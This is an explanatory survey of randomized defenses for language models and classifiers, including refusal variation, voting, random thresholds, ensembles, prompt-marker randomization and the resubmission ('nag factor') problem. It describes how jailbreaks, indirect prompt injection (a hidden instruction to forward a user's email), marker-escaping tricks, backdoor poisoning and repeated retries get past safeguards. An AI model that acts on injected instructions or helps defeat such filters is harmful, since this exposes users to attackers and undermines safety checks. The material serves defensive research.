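# Randomness as a defense for language models: random refusals, smoothing, disagreement checks and voting

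## How sampled answers vary, and three ways to use the variation

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes its answers partly by chance. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with building a weapon, but the same model can refuse a prompt once and answer it fully the next time. Randomized defenses are attempts to use this variation, or randomness that a defender adds, to stop people from getting around the refusals. Some researchers think the variation helps the defender, while others would rather get rid of it.

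### Tokens, temperature and seeds

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To continue a text, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and software called the decoder picks one token. The program running the model adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

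The temperature, τ, sets how much chance there is in the pick. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case of a customer-service program with four possible next tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
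|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Every row uses the same scores, and only the temperature differs. Raising the temperature changes the least likely action from a very rare event to one that a busy service would see throughout the day. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so most software just takes the top token every time (greedy decoding).

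The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that starts from a number called the seed and produces a stream of numbers that look random. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The generator produces a number between 0 and 1, and anything from 0.30 up to 0.60 selects the third token. The same seed, model, prompt and computing conditions produce the same text. Chatbot users normally don't see or choose the seed, so to them each answer is a new random draw.

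Each sampled token affects the ones after it, so an early token can strongly affect whether the model refuses. An answer that opens with "I can't help" will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" probably won't. Because a model can refuse a prompt in one sample and answer it in another, each prompt has a refusal probability r, the chance that one sampled answer is a refusal. The chance that the model complies is h = 1 − r.

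Temperature 0 does not quite push r to 0 or 1 either. Computers round sums, so the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the last digits of a score, and that order depends on which other users' requests the server is handling in the same batch. When two tokens nearly tie, a last-digit difference can change which one scores higher, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The tianpan.co blog post *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. After the lab rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 matched. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of numerical noise has little effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8,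 so it probably shows up mostly on prompts where the model was already uncertain.

Users of commercial models often can't choose temperature 0. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, for developers who use Anthropic's models through OpenRouter, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores, and OpenRouter gives the same notice for Claude Sonnet 5. The company that runs such a model decides how random it is. Refusals can also come from outside the model. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes separate safety classifiers that can decline a request, and developers can have a declined request retried automatically on another model. For a deployed product, r therefore describes the whole system, including any classifiers and retries.

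### How much refusals vary

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The requests came from two test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and were in plain wording with no tricks. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1, for a total of 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

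The label changed at least once for 18% of the requests with Gemma, the steadiest model, and for 28% with Qwen 3, the least steady. Temperature explains much of this variation. Averaged over the four models, labels differed across the five seeds for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

These rates probably overstate the danger, because a change from a refusal to a hedged, partial answer counts as a flip. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%; counting them as compliance gave 17.8%. The 11.4% figure arguably matters most to a defender, since it covers the requests that a model sometimes answered in full and sometimes did not. The judge also adds noise. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers at temperature 0 for 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels in nine of those cases. For Llama, it did so in one case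 out of 643.

Most requests got the same label on all 20 answers, and the variation was concentrated where the rules are unclear. Of 112 requests involving copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. So for most plainly harmful requests to these models, r is close to 1, with intermediate values for a minority of prompts. The models are small by current standards, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way.

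However, a few refusals in a row are weak evidence that a model will keep refusing someone who can keep asking. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, 20 tries will all produce refusals 82% of the time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older model, and got no harmful answers when they tried each request once. They then repeated each request 100 times, with the same wording, at temperature 0.8, the default of the software they used. A judge model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%. Some of the outputs were incoherent, so part of the rise may come from the judge counting nonsense as harmful.

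### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight methods, including translating the request into Zulu or Hmong, wrapping it in a science-fiction story, and attaching a string of 20 tokens that an automatic search has tuned against the model. Researchers score a jailbreak by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and that score depends heavily on the judge. The translation attacks reached 96% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a judge model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

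Jailbreaks are subject to chance as well. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, describe a jailbreak prompt that worked in five attempts out of ten, although the method behind it had a published success rate of 80%. Temperature's effect on jailbreaks is less clear than its effect on plain requests. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that one attack's success rate rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. Monteuuis and colleagues tested other attacks and found shifts of at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. The judge's temperature mattered far more in their tests. When they raised it from 0 to 1, the share of one attack's prompts that a judge called harmful ten times out of ten fell from 86% to 32%.

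In indirect prompt injection, the hostile instruction is in material that the model reads during a task. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page that contains a line, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the user's email to a stranger. The user is the victim, and the attacker may never talk to the model directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers both this form and direct prompt injection, in which the hostile instruction is in the user's own prompt.

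A backdoor is a behavior planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Attackers can plant one by adding poisoned examples to the training data. According to slides by Vassilev, poisoning about 0.001% of the data can be enough to cause failures. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing will usually miss the backdoor.

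Any of these attacks can be adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defense. If a defender deletes random characters from every prompt, an adaptive attacker looks for a prompt that still works with characters missing. A defense that stops existing jailbreaks may therefore not stop the ones people write after reading how it works, and most disputes about randomized defenses are about results against adaptive attackers.

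### What a defender can do with a random draw

Acting on a single draw takes the least compute of the three options. Every chatbot that samples its answers already does this by default, but a defender can also add randomness deliberately, for instance by choosing one of several sets of safety instructions at random for each query. This is called a moving-target defense, because the attacker cannot tune a prompt to a setting that keeps changing. However, if the model happens to draw a harmful answer, no further check stops it, and an attacker who is refused can try again.

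With more computing power, the defender can sample many answers and take a majority vote. The system answers the prompt n times without showing the user, sorts the answers into refusals and compliance, and refuses or complies according to the majority. The vote averages out the variation between answers, which is unwanted in this method.

The defender can also sample many answers and measure how much they disagree. One such measure, semantic entropy, captures how widely the answers vary in meaning. If six of eleven answers comply and five refuse, the split may be a warning that something odd is in the prompt, and the system can abstain or call in a human. However, Larsen's copyright requests produced plenty of disagreement without any attack, and the check can miss a jailbreak that works 99 times in 100, because the answers almost all agree.

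The arithmetic of the vote is simple and worth doing once. With n = 11 the system refuses if at least six answers are refusals, and since separate draws on the same prompt are independent, the chance of that is

P(refuse) = Σ C(11, k) · r^k · (1 − r)^(11 − k), summed from k = 6 to k = 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 11. For r = 0.7 this comes to about 92%, so the vote cuts the chance of a harmful answer from 30% to 8%. For r = 0.4 it comes to about 25%. A single draw would have refused 40% of the time, and the defender has now paid for eleven answers to get a worse result. More copies make it worse still: with n = 101 the system refuses that prompt only about 2% of the time. Voting amplifies whichever side already leads, so it helps only when most single draws are right.

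A defender could set a stricter rule and refuse whenever any of the eleven answers is a refusal. This blocks the r = 0.4 prompt more than 99% of the time, but it also increases false refusals. If the model wrongly refuses a harmless question one time in twenty, the majority rule almost never refuses it, while the strict rule does so 43% of the time, which is too often for most products.

Resampling the output, then, cannot defend against a prompt on which the model usually complies. Randomizing the input might, because it can change r, the probability of refusal. The defender makes altered copies of the prompt, with some characters swapped or some sentences reworded, and the model answers each copy. If a jailbreak has r = 0.1 as written but its altered copies average 0.8, a vote over the answers will usually result in a refusal.

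Rewording a prompt can change whether a model refuses it. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested models at temperature 0 on about 10,000 harmless prompts, grouped into clusters of paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused just under 5% of the prompts. By the researchers' score, about 41% of Mistral's refusals strongly conflicted with its acceptance of very similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The test for what counted as a paraphrase was fairly loose, so some of the pairs may differ in meaning. Attackers can reword prompts as easily as defenders can, so this sensitivity can help either side.

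The defender can also randomize the choice of model by picking one of several for each query, or can ask all of them and compare their answers. Each model has its own r for a given prompt, so a second model may refuse what the first one answers. The benefit depends on whether the models fail on different prompts, since eleven models that fail on the same prompts are not much better than one.

Each of these schemes has drawbacks, and it isn't obvious how much protection the defender gets in return. Randomness may only make attacks harder, by forcing the attacker to submit more attempts or search longer for a prompt that survives the noise. A determined attacker would then still get through. A more ambitious goal is a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. Can randomness provide such a proof for a language model?

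## The case for being unpredictable

The simplest argument for acting on a random draw comes from game theory, the mathematical study of opponents who plan around each other's choices. An attacker can't prepare for a choice the defender hasn't made yet. This argument doesn't require a proof about the model.

### Two filters and a coin

Suppose a chatbot service has two filters for harmful prompts. Swapping some letters for digits gets a prompt past filter A, and translating it into French gets it past filter B. Neither trick works on the other filter, and the attacker has to choose one version to send.

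| | Service runs filter A | Service runs filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker swaps letters for digits | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
| Attacker translates into French | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |

If the service always runs filter A, an attacker who finds this out can swap letters and succeed every time. Always running filter B is no better, because a different trick beats it. But if the service flips a coin after the prompt arrives to choose the filter, either trick works only half the time. More generally, if the service picks A with probability p, the attacker uses whichever trick is likelier to work and succeeds with probability max(p, 1 − p), which is smallest at p = 1/2. Game theorists call this matching pennies, after a game in which two players each show a coin and one wins if the coins match.

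The defense doesn't depend on secrecy. The attacker can know both filters, both tricks and the odds, and will still fail half the time.

However, this argument assumes that the attacker must choose a prompt before the coin is flipped, gets only one try, and has no prompt that gets past both filters. If the coin is flipped again for each prompt, a second try raises the attacker's chance of success to 75%. And if a French prompt containing digits gets past both filters, the coin flip adds no protection. A serious attacker would probably look for such a combination first.

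Indirect prompt injection fits these assumptions better than jailbreaking does. An attacker using injection has to write the hidden instructions in advance and often never sees the result, whereas someone typing jailbreaks into a chatbot sees each refusal and can immediately try again.

### Random thresholds

Computer security researchers applied this reasoning to spam filters and intrusion detectors well before chatbots were common. Such a detector scores each piece of activity and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so an attacker who knows the threshold can stay just below it.

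In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Lisý, Kessl and Pevný analyzed what happens when the defender draws the threshold at random. In their main example, an attacker guessing passwords chooses how many to try per second. The attacker gains more by guessing faster, but the defender blocks the attacker's address if the rate is above the threshold. A low threshold catches slower attacks but also flags many people who have forgotten their password. The researchers took error rates from a real intrusion detection system and calculated the best probability for each threshold.

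For the password detector, the defender should use the threshold that suits ordinary traffic 54% of the time and stricter ones otherwise. The attacker's best reply is to guess at less than half the speed that would have been safe under the best fixed threshold. Across 34 other detector curves, randomizing cut the defender's expected loss by 5% to 20% compared with the best fixed threshold, and by 15% on average. These figures assume that the defender commits to the odds in advance and the attacker knows them. If both sides choose at the same time, the average reduction is only 9%, so the defender does better by publishing the odds.

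Some of the burden of randomizing falls on honest users. In the password example, the defender spends 13.5% of the time at a threshold that flags nearly 80% of harmless activity, so that setting alone would flag about 11% of all harmless activity. Randomizing still does better after the model accounts for false alarms, but a false alarm in that example means an analyst looks at a log, while in a chatbot it would mean refusing someone's legitimate question.

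A chatbot service might use a safety classifier to score each prompt between 0 and 1, and block anything above 0.8. An attacker can then revise a prompt until it scores 0.79 and know that it will pass. If the service picks a threshold uniformly at random between 0.6 and 0.9 for each request, that prompt passes only 37% of the time. But a harmless question that scores 0.7, perhaps from a nurse asking about overdoses, is now blocked a third of the time, although it always passed under the fixed threshold. The nurse will also find the same question answered on some attempts and refused on others, with no explanation that would make sense to her.

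Refusing near the threshold is still much better than refusing a fixed share of all requests at random. A service that did the latter would have to refuse half of its honest users to halve the success rate of attacks.

Deterrence also depends on how much the attacker loses by failing. In the main experiments of Lisý and colleagues, an attacker who was caught lost 2 units, while the top reward was 10. When they raised the penalty to 5 in a simpler version with two thresholds, the defender could stop the attack by choosing the strict threshold often enough. A chatbot user who is refused typically loses a few seconds. The service could increase the penalty by banning accounts, but a random threshold would then get some honest users banned too.

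### Learning a filter by querying it

Randomness slows down an attacker who is trying to find a filter's refusal threshold by sending test prompts. With a fixed threshold, each answer halves the range where it could lie, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of the scale. Suppose instead that the filter refuses 55% of the time just above the middle of its random band and 45% of the time just below. The attacker learns very little from one answer, and needs about 270 repeats to work out which side a prompt is on with a 5% chance of error. Steps far from the band take no more queries than before, but the last few take many more, and the service has a chance to notice thousands of near-identical prompts.

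The noise averages out in the end, though. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, asked what stays hidden from an attacker with unlimited observations. They first proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a fixed filter from data, an attacker can efficiently learn an imitation of it from its outputs, to any accuracy. They then considered a defender who uses one filter with probability p and another the rest of the time. If the two filters disagree on a share Δ of inputs, the attacker's best imitation is wrong on a share

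Δ · min(p, 1 − p)

The attacker's error is largest when the defender chooses between the two classifiers with a fair coin. It is then Δ/2, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree. Choosing this way between two spam filters that disagree on 10% of messages would leave the attacker with a 5% error.

That is not much protection. In the paper's model of a targeted attack, the attacker crafts one message to beat whichever filter seems the better target. The defender's best response is again to pick each filter half the time, and the attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the rate at which the filters disagree. In the matching-pennies example this would be 50%, since a trick that beats one filter never beats the other. For the two spam filters it is 95%. Randomizing protects less when the filters are better, because two accurate filters can't disagree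 often. If each is wrong on 2% of messages, they disagree on at most 4%, and the attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. An attacker who knows enough to find a message that both filters miss will succeed every time, however the defender chooses between them.

Vorobeychik and Li also looked at indiscriminate attacks, such as bulk spam, where the attacker can't pick out a particular input. Against these attacks, the defender should usually run the more accurate filter. Their experiments on email from the company Enron fit the theory. Randomizing between two filters, each trained on half of the features, made the imitation less accurate, but the benefit faded as the filters got more training data and became more alike.

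### Do random mixtures of classifiers hold up?

So the value of the coin depends on how often an attacker can fool either of two classifiers but not both with the same change. Researchers have studied this most closely for image classifiers, where an attacker alters every pixel slightly so that the classifier mistakes, say, a cat for a truck. The standard defense is to train the classifier on altered images, which is called adversarial training.

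Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) gave a theoretical reason to randomize in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They proved that if neither side randomizes and the attacker is penalized even slightly for altering inputs, there is no Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. The best attack moves inputs just across the classifier's boundary. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip where they land, but this creates a new best attack. They also proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers performs better in the worst case. The defender can build one by adding a second classifier, designed to withstand the best attack on the first, and choosing between the two at random.

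On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the mixture classified 55% of images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained classifier. Its accuracy on unaltered images was slightly lower, 80% against 83%. The attack was adaptive in that it used the mixture's exact odds and searched for changes that raised the average error of the two classifiers.

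Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let the attacker randomize as well. In their toy example, half of the data sits at 0 on a line and belongs to class "minus", and the other half belongs to class "plus" and is split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels everything left of −1/2 as plus, the other labels everything right of 1/2 as plus, and each labels the rest as minus. Under attack, either one alone gets every point wrong. Flipping a coin between them lowers the error to 3/4. The points at 0 are now classified correctly half the time, because the attacker has to move each of them either left or right, and each direction fools only one classifier. The coin flip doesn't help with the plus points, because moving them to 0 fools both classifiers. If the attacker also flips a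 coin to decide which way to move the points at 0, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The researchers proved that under mild technical conditions such games always have at least an approximate equilibrium of this kind.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, overturned the experimental result by showing that the attack used to test the mixture was badly suited to it. An attack on the average error effectively targets an in-between classifier that the defender never runs, so it can produce a change that fools neither real classifier even when a change that fools one of them exists. They proved this for simple linear classifiers and designed a new attack, ARC, which works through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if the mixture's accuracy doesn't go up.

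They rebuilt the mixture with a small network, ResNet-20. Its accuracy was 61.1% under the old attack and 40.7% under ARC. The single adversarially trained classifier scored 45.7%, so the defender would have done better using it alone. The same was true for all five network designs and all four image sets they tried. Giving the old attack more random starting points made it slightly weaker, so more computation would not have exposed the problem.

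A second test came closer to matching pennies. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three published classifiers whose training had given them different weak points. Each failed completely against image changes designed for it, but kept about 87% accuracy against changes designed for the others. If an attacker could fool only one of the three at a time, picking a classifier at random should have kept nearly 60% accuracy. The ARC attack reduced it to 15%, so for most images it must have found changes that fooled two or three classifiers at once. A defender who only checks whether attacks on one model also work on another can easily miss such changes.

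The next year the same two researchers worked out when a random mixture does help. In Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, the adversarial risk η of a classifier is the share of inputs it gets wrong under the best attack. Let D be the share of inputs for which an attacker can fool either of two classifiers, but not both with the same change. Randomizing beats the better classifier exactly when

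D > |η₁ − η₂|

and the best choice is then an even coin, with risk (η₁ + η₂ − D)/2. Take two classifiers with risks of 50% and 54%. If D is 10%, the coin lowers the risk to 47%. If D is 3%, the defender should just use the first classifier. The 2020 mixture failed this test because its second classifier had a risk of 100%, having been trained only on attacks against the first.

They therefore trained each new classifier against attacks on the whole mixture. Five ResNet-20 classifiers trained this way reached 47.4% accuracy under ARC, a modest gain over the 42.0% for one. A random mixture of four did about as well as a conventional ensemble of four that averages its members' outputs (46.4% against 46.3%), but used a quarter of the computation per image, which was its main practical advantage here.

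Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extended the rule to any number of classifiers. They defined a "matching penny gap" for each input. This is the share of the mixture made up of classifiers that an attacker can fool individually, minus the largest share that a single change to the input can fool at once. The risk of the mixture equals the average risk of its members minus the average gap. They also proved that for any random classifier on a two-class problem, some fixed classifier does at least as well, which is a central argument for fixed defenses. These results concern average error, so they don't cover an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success.

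### Moving targets for language models

A defense can randomize many parts of a language model's setup. *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) proposed changing the decoding settings for every request, namely the temperature and the limits on how many of the most likely tokens the decoder may choose from. The defense also switches between rewordings of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service places before each conversation. It first tests many settings on harmful prompts and uses the results to adjust the odds of choosing each one. The published pseudocode lowers the odds of settings that produced refusals, which is the opposite of what a defender would want, so it is unclear exactly what the researchers ran.

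The tests covered five open models of about 7 billion parameters and four kinds of jailbreak. Two of the models resisted every attack with no defense, and fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded on two others. Most of the evidence therefore comes from Dolphin, an "uncensored" version of Llama 2, where the defense cut the average attack success rate from 33% to 15%. But the 33% comes from a test in which the attacker could also choose the decoding settings that suited the attack. When the attacker couldn't choose them, the undefended model's average was 20%, so the improvement is much smaller for a service that controls its own settings.

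Unpredictability also seems unlikely to explain the defense's gains. Chen and colleagues compared their full defense with two simpler versions, one that drew decoding settings at random and one that kept them fixed. On Dolphin, attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average against random settings and 51% against fixed ones. The gain seems to have come from choosing better settings and system prompts, which a defender could choose once and keep. The jailbreak prompts were ready-made, and none were tuned against the changing defense. The test with attacker-chosen settings came closer to an adaptive attack, but the defense's four scores in it are the same numbers as in the main results, listed under different attacks, apparently because of a copying error.

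Random decoding settings can also make a model less safe. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2024) raised the attack success rate from 0% to more than 95% across 11 open models only by varying these settings. A defender who draws settings from a wide range will sometimes draw one at which the model's safety training works poorly.

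Randomizing the layout of the prompt looks more promising, at least against prompt injection. An application that summarizes documents can put the document between two markers, such as curly brackets, and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them. An attacker who knows the markers can include a closing bracket in the document, so that the text after it seems to come from the application. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense against this called polymorphic prompt assembling, which randomly picks a pair of markers from a list of 84 for each request.

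Suppose there are N pairs, the attacker knows the whole list, and a correct guess always succeeds. If q is the chance that an attack works despite a wrong guess, the total chance of success is

P = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N) · q

With 100 pairs and q = 5%, P is 5.95%. With 1,000 pairs and q = 1%, it is about 1.1%. For the actual list, where q averaged at most 5%, the formula gives about 6%, of which lucky guesses account for only 1.2 percentage points. Most of the risk comes from attacks that work without a correct guess, so the quality of the markers matters a lot. Long rows of ordinary symbols with labels such as "BEGIN" worked best, while emoji never brought q below 10%.

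In tests with 1,200 attack texts based on 12 known methods, the attack success rate was 1.8% for GPT-3.5, 1.9% for GPT-4, 4.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% for Llama 3. These figures probably overstate how well the defense works. The researchers had refined the markers using variants of the strongest attacks in the same collection, and they analyzed attacks that guess the markers in theory but did not test them.

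A fixed list is also weak because the model may repeat a marker in an answer, and an attacker can then put that marker in later attacks and wait for it to come up again. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) used the time, a session number and a random value to generate a fresh pair of markers for every request. They tested the fixed list and the fresh markers 100 times each against an injection written in an urgent tone and in "leetspeak" (digits in place of letters). On Llama 3.3 70B, the injection's success rate fell from 88% with the fixed list to 38% with fresh markers. On the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it fell from 45% to 38%, a difference that could easily be chance.

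A newer attack text was enough to raise the success rate against the original defense from 8.2% the year before to 88%. The attacks were again fixed templates. The leetspeak text didn't reuse any marker that the model had leaked, so the improvement on Llama may be due more to how the new markers look than to their unpredictability. When an attack asked the model to repeat its markers, the model did so every time under both versions of the defense, although a fresh marker is useless to the attacker by the next request.

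Unlike random refusals, random markers do almost no harm to honest users. Dorzhiev and Liu ran 100 harmless requests, including translations and math problems, and had a model grade the answers out of 5. The average was 5.00 with fresh markers and 4.96 with no defense.

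## The case for fixed defenses

Other researchers think defenders should remove randomness wherever they can. They think it makes a defense look stronger than it is and gives a patient attacker extra chances. Most of their evidence comes from image classifiers, where several random defenses looked strong until someone designed an attack for them.

### Attacking the average

An attacker with a copy of an image classifier can compute its gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker changes the image slightly to raise the error, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Random transformations seemed likely to disrupt this. One defense enlarged each image to a random size and placed it at a random position on a blank background, so a gradient computed for one size and position was of little use for the next. In its designers' strongest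 test, the classifier still got 32.8% of images right. The designers dismissed an attack on a larger set of sizes and positions as "computationally impossible".

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, carried out that attack. They used a method called expectation over transformation, which optimizes the image against the average effect of the defense. The attacker looks for an altered image x′, within the allowed distance of the original, that maximizes

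E_{t∼T} [ L(f(t(x′)), y) ]

Here t is a transformation drawn from the defender's distribution T, f is the classifier, y is the correct label, L measures the error, and E is the average over draws. The attacker has to know the distribution but not which transformation the defender will draw. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the attacker can take each step by drawing a few transformations, computing a gradient for each and averaging them.

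The attack cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a success only when the same altered image fooled the classifier on all ten draws. Accuracy also fell to 0% for a defense that randomly switched off parts of the network, or to below 10% under the ten-draw rule. Randomness had made the gradient noisy without making the classifier much harder to fool. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concluded more generally that adding randomness rarely helps a defense unless there is a principled reason for it.

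The averaging attack can also fail, as it did against random mixtures of classifiers, and make a weak defense look strong. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) built a defense from a pool of 33 transformations, such as blurring and compression, and tuned it to be as strong as possible. On a set of large photographs, the defense kept 71% accuracy under the usual averaging attack but only 6% under an improved one. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the figures were 34% and 30%, so an evaluator can't apply a fixed correction to results from the weaker attack.

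### The nag factor

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) object that an attacker facing a random defense can send the same input again. They call this the nag factor, after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it.

Suppose a random classifier gets a particular input right with probability p. If the defense draws fresh noise each time, the draws are independent, and the chance that it gets the input right on all T submissions is

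p^T

Suppose an attacker submits the same input T times, and each answer has a probability p, below 1, of being right. If the defender draws new noise for each submission, the chance that every answer is right shrinks toward zero as T grows. Resetting the random seed before every input makes the defender reuse the same noise. The first answer is still right with probability p, because that one draw is random, but every later answer is the same as the first, so the chance of surviving T submissions stays at p.

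With p = 0.95, the random and fixed versions each stop about 950 of 1,000 hostile inputs on the first submission. If each input is submitted 20 times, the random version stops only about 358 of them on every attempt, and after 100 submissions only about 6. The fixed version still stops about 950, because it makes the same decision each time it receives the same input.

This inequality holds only on average over seeds, although Lucas and colleagues write it as if it held for every input. About 50 of the 1,000 inputs get past the fixed version on the first try and every time after, so an attacker who finds one of them doesn't need to keep retrying.

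Voting reduces the risk from repeated attempts but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, a vote over 11 answers raised the chance of refusal from 70% to 92%. An attacker who can trigger that vote ten times still has a 56% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Lucas and colleagues measured this effect on a classifier defended by randomized smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an image and returns the majority label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of various sizes. The attacker resubmitted the same images without altering them. As the number of tries grew, the random version did worse than the fixed one at every vote size, including the 100 copies that the original smoothing experiments used.

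### Does fixing the noise weaken the defense?

The nag factor would matter less if fresh noise made each attempt much harder. To test this, Lucas and colleagues built fixed-seed versions of three random defenses and ran the same gradient attack on the random and fixed versions of each.

For smoothing, the two versions reached the same accuracy under attack at around five copies. With that many, the benefit came from combining several nearby copies of the image, whether or not the noise was new. The second defense adds noise to an image and then adjusts the image to look more typical, as scored by a network called an energy-based model. Its two versions performed almost identically even with a single copy.

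The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from pictures) before classification.

| Noise used by DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One fixed seed | 67% |
| Two seeds in alternation | 83% |
| Fresh noise every time | 88% |

With three seeds in rotation, the defense did as well as with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasize that one seed preserves three quarters of the robustness, so most of it must come from the cleaning. But the other quarter, 21 percentage points, depended on noise that changed between queries. Rotating three seeds is an attractive compromise because an attacker who resubmits an image can get at most three different results, though the attacker can see all of them in three tries.

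Later work suggests that randomness deserves more credit. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the exact noise values the defense would use. The common type of diffusion model adds noise at the start and again during the cleaning. The defense kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the initial noise, but lost most of it when the attacker knew both. Lucas and colleagues treated the initial noise as the only random part of DiffPure. If the later noise kept varying in their test, the 67% is too high for a fully fixed version.

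Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured this on CIFAR-10. With fresh noise, accuracy was 71.9% under an ordinary gradient attack and 59.3% under the averaging attack. With fixed noise that the attacker knew, it was 23.7%. On the larger ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5% when the attacker knew the noise. The cause seems to be that each noise draw has its own weak spot. Attacks tuned to two different seeds pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average correlation of 0.08. The averaging attack had a correlation of 0.17 with the best attack on the seed in use.

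But a random defense that scores 59.3% on one submission can lose its advantage quickly if the attacker resubmits. In the worst case for the defender, where every image has the same 59.3% chance of surviving each try, only 35% would survive two tries and 21% three, which is below the 23.7% that survive when the attacker knows the seed. The real decline is probably slower, because some images are much safer than others. Two later papers on diffusion defenses, *DiffHammer* and *DiffBreak*, also conclude that testing each attack once understates the risk from resubmission, and *DiffBreak* reports that robustness "collapses" when a test accounts for it.

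Evaluators can also check fixed defenses by brute force. Lucas and colleagues took a slice of the space around an image, with one to six dimensions, and tested every point on a grid. If the grid turns up misclassified points that a gradient attack missed, the defense has probably made its weaknesses harder to find. They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a fixed defense that other researchers had already broken. Of the images that at least one search method could exploit, one run of the gradient attack found 63% and the grid found 95%. On an undefended classifier, the figures were 92% and 98%. This comparison is much harder to make for a random defense, because the same point can fool the classifier on one draw and not on the next.

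### Replacing a random classifier with a fixed one

A theorem by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues gives the case for fixed defenses a mathematical basis. It covers two-class problems, such as deciding whether to block a prompt. Suppose a random filter blocks prompt x with probability b(x). It can do this by drawing a number α between 0 and 1 for each prompt and blocking the prompt if b(x) is larger than α. The random filter is then a random choice among fixed filters that differ only in their threshold α.

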